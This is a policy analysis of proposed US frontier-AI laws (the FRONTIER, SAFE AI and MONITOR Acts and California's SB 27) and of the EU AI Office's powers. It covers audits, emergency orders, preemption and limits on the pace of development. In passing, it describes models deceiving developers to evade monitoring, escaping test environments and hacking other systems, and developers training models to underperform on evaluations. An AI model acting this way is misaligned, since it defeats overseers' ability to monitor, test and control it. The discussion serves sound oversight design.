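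The July bill dropped all of this except one fee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives CAISI's regulatory work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, defined as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section creates an office for the Under Secretary, provides a budget or allows hiring outside the usual rules. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but it would cover only the cost of registering them, so it could not fund examinations of auditors.

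The under secretary would nevertheless have to issue three sets of regulations in the first 180 days, on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing auditors and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The bill also requires two confidential reporting systems. The formal steps for a single rule can take up to eight months, so even a well-staffed office would probably miss the deadline. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

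A delay would postpone the assessments, because the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If the regulations took the full 180 days, the assessments could start no sooner than about 18 months after the bill became law. If the under secretary never licensed an auditor, the assessments would never start. The Commerce Secretary could prevent a delay by lending the under secretary CAISI's staff, but the bill does not require this, so a Secretary who disliked the law could weaken it by not lending them.

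Trahan's November revision replaced the under secretary with an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. An assistant secretary ranks lower than an under secretary, but the law would establish this one's office, so a Secretary could not abolish it by internal order. Senators could also question the nominee in public about ties to the AI industry. But the post could stay empty while the Senate delayed a vote, and the office would still need money from Congress every year.

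### Three tiers of developer

The July bill sorts developers into tiers by the size of their models and by their finances over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies together. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
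| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside firm for a yearly compliance audit; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO for continuous assessment |

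The June draft's only financial threshold was $500 million in revenue, and every company above it would have needed an IVO. Under the July bill, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would not need one, but a developer with $60 million in revenue and heavy spending would now have to publish a framework. A start-up that had spent billions but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because a company must pass both financial tests to move up.

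The under secretary could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. The compute threshold should be adjustable downward, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. The bill directs the under secretary to take more efficient training into account, but the under secretary could lawfully only leave the compute threshold unchanged or raise it, which would make the problem worse.

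"Critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The 72-hour limit for reporting is a clear improvement on the June draft, which allowed 15 days for most incidents. But discovering in a test that a model could do serious harm is not an incident under this definition, so the government would have to learn of it from the report on internal use, the auditor or the report that accompanies the release.

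### What the auditors would do

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. The under secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The developer would then choose which licensed IVO to hire.

The yearly compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and the auditor needs no licence. The IVO judges whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

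The IVO could see unredacted records, interview employees and examine systems, including those the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get the conclusions softened before the under secretary saw them. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the IVO another seven to say whether that response was enough. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

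If an IVO decided between reports that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have to say so within seven days. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

Under the IVO's unusual standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. An auditor who expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits could accept a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Most people would want a lower chance, and the developer will usually have the most optimistic estimate of the benefits. The under secretary should set a maximum acceptable risk in the licensing rules,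 if the bill's definition leaves room for one.

The bill also leaves a gap between an auditor's advice and an emergency order. It sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, blocking its access or failing to answer its report, but none for rejecting its recommendations. The under secretary would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might help. If they don't, the government's main remedy for a serious but not imminent fault would be to publish the auditor's criticism. Bank supervisors can issue a formal order in that situation.

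### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argues in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private auditors can keep pace with AI companies better than officials can, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The argument has some merit, since a private firm can pay market salaries and change its methods without writing a new regulation. But it also helps justify a bill that gives its own regulator no staff.

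A company can replace a strict auditor, which is also a problem with the Accord's auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but companies still pay their auditors.

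An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, which already required factories to hire private auditors to measure pollution. For half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

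AI auditing would have the same conflict in a much smaller market. If only five or six developers qualified as very large, an IVO might get nearly all its assessment income from one or two of them, yet it would still have to prove its independence from the AI industry.

The sponsors included safeguards. For the yearly compliance audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The July bill does not repeat those bans for IVOs, whose work matters more, but requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it good reason to report faults, if somebody in government checks its work. The Government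 Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were independent and numerous enough.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on auditors, because the bill protects a licensed IVO from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. The exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection makes the licensing office the main check on a careless auditor, and in July that office consisted of one appointed official.

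Employees could help expose a bad audit, but the July bill protects them less than the June draft did. The draft would have given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could still report a critical safety incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but this option would not cover an engineer who saw a manager hide test results from the auditor.

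Congress could fix much of this by having the office assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a levy on all developers. The developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

### How an emergency order works

The Commerce Secretary, not the under secretary, would decide whether to suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the Secretary could act even if the disaster itself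 were some way off.

The Secretary first makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using the model poses such a risk. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to reply and correct the fault. If there is no time, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. It may suspend the model completely or restrict only certain users, uses or means of access. Congress receives a copy within three days.

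The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. Anthropic received neither a hearing nor written evidence in June. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the developer would be arguing before the department that issued the order.

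To keep the restriction in force, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Once the developer has met the conditions stated in the order, it can ask for the order to end, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

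A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Fable was off the market for 19 days, and an order that short could end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Congress could fix this by allowing a quick, private court review of any provisional order that lasts more than about a week.

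The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule is meant to prevent improvised controls, but its effect depends on the reason an official gives. A later Secretary could again cite diversion to foreign military intelligence and claim that export law still applied. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

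A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Attorney General would have to sue for the money in federal court, where the company could have a jury, so the penalty should be valid under the *Jarkesy* decision. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

### The example model

The example model's developer has $20 billion in revenue and spends $15 billion on AI, which makes it a very large frontier developer. If the system were fully running, an IVO would already have been inside the company and could have read the test results during the two months of internal deployment. Without an IVO, the government might have waited for the next quarterly report on internal use. That report might have arrived on release day, since those two months and the 30 days before release add up to about three months.

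Suppose the IVO tells the Secretary that the model's ability to attack networks poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to judge whether one attack could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage, which an attack on a power grid or a large hospital system might. On day 10 of the 30, the Secretary delivers a provisional order forbidding release and internal use. The developer waits until day 20 to request a hearing, so the decision is due by day 50, five days before the order lapses. Unless the developer fixes the problem sooner, a final order issued on day 50 would last until day 140 and delay the release by at least 110 days. Renewals could delay it further.

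If the developer released the model on day 30 anyway and kept it on sale for 60 days, the fines could reach $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A court might count the release and the continued internal use as separate violations, which would double the maximum to $1.2 billion. The company's revenue over the same 60 days would be about $3.3 billion. Its managers would probably worry more about prison than about the fines. Once the Attorney General proved the violation, a judge would also have to order the company to comply. Refusing to hire an IVO for 60 days would cost at most $60 million, little more than one day's revenue.

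The version trained with 8×10^25 operations would fall outside the bill, so neither the bill's oversight requirements nor its emergency power would apply. In a crisis, officials could still try to stop it with an export control letter, because the ban on other methods protects only models above the threshold.

### Preemption

Congressman Jay Obernolte wanted a federal law to replace differing state rules. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". This was the bill's main attraction for developers, who would accept audits and emergency orders in return for one set of rules.

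The June draft went furthest, with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), this would have covered the California training-data law that xAI challenged in court. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's own rules on transparency and audits would also have lapsed after three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer demand more than Congress did. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought the preemption made it "net-negative as written".

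The July bill narrowed preemption to three subjects, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them and which incidents they must report. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. The change won over some critics. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to another release on the same site.

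The July preemption was narrower than June's, but it had no expiry date. It targeted the strongest state laws on frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits. But the bill may not have blocked even these laws. It barred states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in its statutes were not new.

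The timing of preemption made the problem worse. The bill did not delay it, so it would apparently begin as soon as the bill became law. Developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits, and the federal system for reporting incidents could take 180 days to open. States could not enforce their own versions of these requirements in the meantime. If the new under secretary had no staff, the country might have less oversight after the law passed than before.

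State attorneys general would have partly offset the loss. They could request confidential reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, an arrangement Trahan's office compared to the Clean Air Act. Having several enforcers would help if the Justice Department refused to act. But state attorneys general could not license auditors, issue emergency orders or enforce federal duties that had not yet taken effect.

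Trahan's November revision reversed the bill's position on preemption, leaving state law in force. This mattered most for New York, whose office for frontier AI is due to start work on 1 January 2027. If the federal office is slow or underfunded, state offices could still partly fill the gap in oversight. The reversal may lose the bill support from Republicans and developers who wanted a single standard. If preemption returns in a later compromise, Congress could delay it until the federal rules are in force, the first IVO has a licence and the federal office has enough staff to check that IVO's work.

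## The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act: approval before release and limits on pace

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without asking permission, but two proposals from the first week of December 2026 would not. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The MONITOR Act would keep an advanced model off the market until the government had approved it.

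Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks both above all earlier federal AI bills and considers SAFE the stronger of the two.

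### When nobody has approved a model

Reviews can run late, so a testing law has to specify whether a developer may release a model before its review is finished. OpenAI proposed the answer most favourable to developers in a June 2026 policy blueprint. Developers would have to submit their models to a federal test, but the testers could not block a release, and a developer could release its model once the deadline had passed. Companies would know how long they had to wait, but an understaffed agency would miss deadlines, and the models that took longest to test might well be the most dangerous.

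SAFE would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Once the evaluators had finished their tests, the developer could presumably still release the model unless the Secretary blocked it.

Under MONITOR, a developer that received no response from the government could not release its model, since release without approval would be illegal. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But it would also have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June against the government's wishes, which the company could lawfully have done.

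Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. That fits poorly with the company's statement after the Fable episode that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

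If a review misses its deadline, Congress could also let the developer release its model to a small group of vetted customers, as OpenAI did with about 20 companies in June, while general release waits for a decision. The testers would get more time, and the developer would have some income and a reason to keep cooperating.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, whereas the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on private auditors. The government evaluators would be on site, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but they would also test each model themselves, before the company used it internally and again before release.

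In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted the law to require them everywhere. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a precedent at the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens.

Hiring the evaluators would be hard. Placing ten at each of six companies would take 60 specialists, and Romney's bill would have let its review office hire only 50 people outside the usual pay rules. Private auditing firms could pay more, but a developer could not replace a government evaluator for being strict.

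The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 did not restrict internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They also asked for the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards, and SAFE would meet both requests.

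The law would need to define internal deployment carefully. A developer saves many intermediate versions of a model during training, and its staff try some of them out. Requiring a government test for every version would constantly interrupt the work, but testing only the finished model would let the company use a nearly finished one for months. The test could sensibly come before a version first does real work, such as writing code that the company keeps, or gains access to systems connected to the internet. Staff could still try new versions in a sealed environment.

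Even this rule would miss some of the incidents that prompted the bill. Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model still in testing has not been deployed, and it may escape during the safety test itself. Before examining the model, the evaluators would therefore have to check how well the company had isolated its test and training computers.

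### Liability for unintended actions

SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a bank might tell an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the bank's own network, and the agent might break into a supplier's network without being told to. A rule that the developer pays would spare the supplier the disputes over fault that Tutt described. Congress would have to make clear that the rule applies even to a developer who took every reasonable precaution.

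The rule would apparently not cover a criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital, because the criminal intends the attack. The hospital would then need some other ground for suing the developer.

Liability would give developers a reason to fix dangers that the government's standards had overlooked, but it would do less to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $200 billion can lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $200 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent the larger one. Only tests and standards can address that part of the risk.

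### The 18-month wait

The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of SAFE's requirements would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, those requirements would start in September 2028.

AI may change a great deal before then. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help, as early as the summer of 2027. Until the rest of the law took effect, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no evaluators inside the company to warn that it should be stopped.

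CAISI would need some of the time to hire staff and write standards. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for the government to publish AI hazard levels, and the safeguards each requires, within six months. Congress could also make companies admit evaluators within 90 days after the law passes and delay only the duties that depend on finished standards. The evaluators would then have more than a year to learn how each company works, which should improve the standards.

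### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE would let CAISI require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI improves. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* takes its name from the same idea. SAFE's limits would let development continue, unlike the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, also concerns AI that improves itself, but monitoring such work does not slow it.

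The draft would require companies to "specify" the bounds, so CAISI would need clear authority to reject loose ones. Otherwise, each company could choose a limit it never expected to reach.

To limit capabilities, CAISI could, for example, measure the length of the software tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation, introduced this measure in 2025. If a developer's best model reached 16 hours and the rule allowed that figure to double every six months, the limit would be about 23 hours after three months, 32 after six and 64 after a year.

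While the developer trains a new model, the evaluators test it. In month three it manages 20 hours, so training continues. In month four it manages 28 hours, which is above the limit of about 25. The developer must stop training and may not use the new version until the limit reaches 28 hours, about 26 days later.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the model's true figure might be from 19 to 42 hours. The developer would not have to wait if the figure were 19 hours, but would have to wait more than four months if it were 42. METR's published estimates have often had wider margins of error than this.

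This is the best objection to capability limits, which have no equivalent of the shared accounting rules used to calculate banks' capital. CAISI could reduce the harm from mistakes by using several kinds of test and responding to a first breach only with a closer examination. The developer would have to stop if a second test confirmed the result. The limit would take effect more slowly, but a company would be less likely to lose months of work over a bad measurement.

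#### Counting computers instead

Inputs are easier to measure. Evaluators can count the chips in a data centre and compare its electricity use with its records of what the chips were doing. A rule might let a developer increase the computing it uses for research by up to half every six months.

Better training methods would weaken this limit. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, each operation becomes about 1.7 times as productive in six months. The 1.5-fold growth in research computing that the rule allows then becomes about 2.6-fold growth in effective computing. If AI agents found better methods twice as fast, effective computing would grow 4.5-fold. The limit would thus be weakest during recursive self-improvement, when people would need it most.

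A California bill, SB 27, is meant to slow that process more directly. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December, and its limits would start on 1 April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by supporters of the bill who advised one of its co-sponsors, describes two mechanisms. The first would cap the share of its computing that a very large developer could use for frontier AI research, including running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period after each change to a model's weights. During that period, the developer could test the model and sell access to it, but could not use it to automate its own research.

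The cap limits only the share of computing used for research, so a company that doubled its stock of computers could double its research computing and still comply. The waiting period is more promising. If each model needed 60 days to build its successor, a company could produce about six generations in a year. A 60-day wait before each model could start work would reduce that to three. Evaluators could check compliance without measuring capability. They would need a record of when the weights last changed, which a digital fingerprint of the file can provide, and proof of what the model had been doing since.

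#### Evasion and human oversight

Companies usually want their models to do well in tests, but a growth limit would give them a reason to want lower scores. A developer could withhold a model's usual tools during testing, or train it to do badly on tasks that look like the evaluators' tests. Evaluators inside the company could compare the scores with the work the model does for staff, and would catch the developer if a model failed a 20-hour test but regularly finished 40-hour projects.

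A developer might instead exaggerate its starting score. If the model in the example had started at 24 hours instead of 16, every later limit would be 50 percent higher. The rule would also have to cover subsidiaries and computers rented abroad. Under a waiting period like California's, a developer might ask a friendly customer to do the research with the new model, so lawmakers would have to extend the ban to contractors.

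SAFE would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A company could record a human approval for every step, but the record would mean little if nobody had time to check the work. An engineer who approves 400 changes to a program in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Evaluators could insert known faults into the changes and count how many the engineers find. Engineers who miss 17 out of 20 are not meaningfully supervising the work.

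CAISI would first need to know how much of the research AI already does. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Those disclosures would help CAISI set a realistic level of oversight.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes sorting models into hazard levels, much like the safety levels of biological laboratories, and requiring stronger safeguards at each higher level instead of limiting speed. Developers could move as fast as they liked if their safeguards kept up. Officials would not have to measure growth, though they would still have to measure danger. This approach would suit people who mainly fear misuse or theft, but not those who fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can learn what safeguards it needs.

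### Delay, foreign rivals and political pressure

If the example model's developer expected the model to raise its revenue by a fifth, each month spent waiting for approval would cost the company about $330 million. It would have good reason to lobby against the law, but also to pay for a faster review. Congress could set a fee in the statute to fund more evaluators.

Delay can also make people less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps those who repair them, and attackers may find the same flaws with other tools before the model is approved. Early access for defenders, which the June 2026 order arranges through trusted partners, would address most of this objection.

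Foreign competition is a harder problem for growth limits than for release tests, because the limits would apply all the time. In the invented example, suppose capabilities would double every four months without a limit, and a foreign rival is six months behind. If the rule slowed American developers to a doubling every six months and the rival kept doubling every four, the rival would catch up in 18 months.

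The rival might not keep that pace. Foreign developers that imitate the output of American models would slow down too, and export controls on chips could hold back the others. But a rival with enough chips and ideas of its own would not need American progress. CAISI should therefore review the limit regularly and loosen it if the danger of losing the lead outweighs the danger from American companies' speed.

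A President could also abuse the power to block a model to punish or favour a company. MONITOR would be easier to abuse than SAFE, because officials could hurt a company by not answering its application. Under SAFE the Secretary would have to make a decision, which a court could review. Schiff could make MONITOR harder to abuse by adding a firm deadline and a duty to give written reasons.

A Secretary might also let a favoured company release an unsafe model. Published standards would make that harder to hide. States could also help, because neither bill would override stronger state laws. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

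### The example model under both bills

If SAFE were fully in force, evaluators would test the example model before the two months of internal use. About three months before the planned release, they would probably discover that the model could attack networks, when the company could still change its plans fairly easily. CAISI could keep the model in a sealed environment until the company had better safeguards. The company might still release the model on day 30 if it met the government's standards, but the Secretary could block the release if it didn't.

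A growth limit might have stopped the project even earlier, but only if CAISI's tests included hacking. A model can suddenly become much better at breaking into networks while making ordinary progress at writing software.

During SAFE's first 18 months, the developer could use the model internally without a government test. The Secretary could issue an emergency order but might not know that the model existed. Once the liability rule applied, the developer would have to compensate any outside company whose network the model attacked without being instructed to.

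Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model on day 30 without approval, even if the regulator had not begun its review. The private auditors would probably find the hacking ability, and the regulator could refuse approval or wait for better safeguards. But MONITOR requires approval for release, so the developer could apparently have used the model without approval for the previous two months.

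Under OpenAI's blueprint, federal testers might find the same ability, but they could only warn the developer and the public. The developer could release the model once the test ended or its deadline passed.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Senate leaders seemed close to a bill of their own in September 2026. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators' draft would give the government power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm.

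Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that senators did not expect any of three other AI bills to move: Kennedy's kill switch bill, the Sanders ban and a safety bill from Hawley. By 9 October, a reported bill from the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing after the November elections.

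Democrats won those elections and take control of Congress in January 2027. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, would normally become its chair. In October she published principles for AI regulation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Schiff will have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act in the new Congress. Beyer is still asking experts for comments on the SAFE AI Act.

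A Democratic majority will not be enough, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the use of extended debate to block a vote. SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Other Republicans may accept parts of SAFE. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", which is close to SAFE's emergency power.

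President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, and neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s. Trump might accept testing and an emergency power, because his administration already uses both. He is more likely to veto a bill over growth limits, since he delayed his own executive order in May for fear of losing the lead over China.

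The sponsors' best chance may be to attach their bill to one that Congress considers essential, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within ten days, its only override of his first term. But if SAFE became law as part of the December 2027 defence bill and kept its 18-month delay, most of its requirements would start in June 2029, five months after the next President takes office.

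## The European AI Office: a central regulator that can fine and restrict

The European AI Office already has many of the powers that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department. It enforces the part of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 that covers general-purpose models. Developers of those models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026).

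### A regulator inside the Commission

The Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Office is a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office's staff question developers and test models, but the Commission makes formal decisions such as fines, normally through its 27 commissioners, one from each member state. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it the same way. The Commission would keep its powers, because they come from the Act.

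Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission funds the Office from its own budget. In the non-binding preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, legislators wrote that the Commission should give the Office adequate resources and enough permanent experts, but they named no sum.

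The Office alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning products that use a model. If a hospital in Lyon buys diagnostic software from a small company, a French authority supervises it. If OpenAI builds a product on its own model, the amended *Article 75* generally puts the Office in charge of both. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national authority can ask the Office to act against one of these systems, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

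Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in central enforcement. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, relies on 27 national authorities, some of which critics have called underfunded and inconsistent. National enforcement of the AI Act has started slowly. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) notes that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming one.

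### What a developer must do before release

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm in the EU. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the same threshold. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing this risk because of the model's test results, number of users or access to tools. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, whereas the two Senate bills leave that decision to Congress.

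Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

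A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework and to send the Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the model's release date. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta has refused to sign. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, though signing does not prove that a company is obeying the law.

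A developer can send in its report and release the model without waiting for an answer, so none of this amounts to a licence. The model can go on sale even if the Office has no time to read the report, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would stay off the market until the regulator responded with an approval. In Europe, the developer also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and the Office has to find fault with them afterwards.

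### From a request for information to a recall

The Office's powers over models escalate in steps, though it need not always follow that order. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, asking for information without compelling an answer.

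If the documents do not provide enough information, the Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially if its Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, sends it a formal alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the tests.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure, the European Commission can ask for testers to have access to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so that the company cannot learn the test questions.

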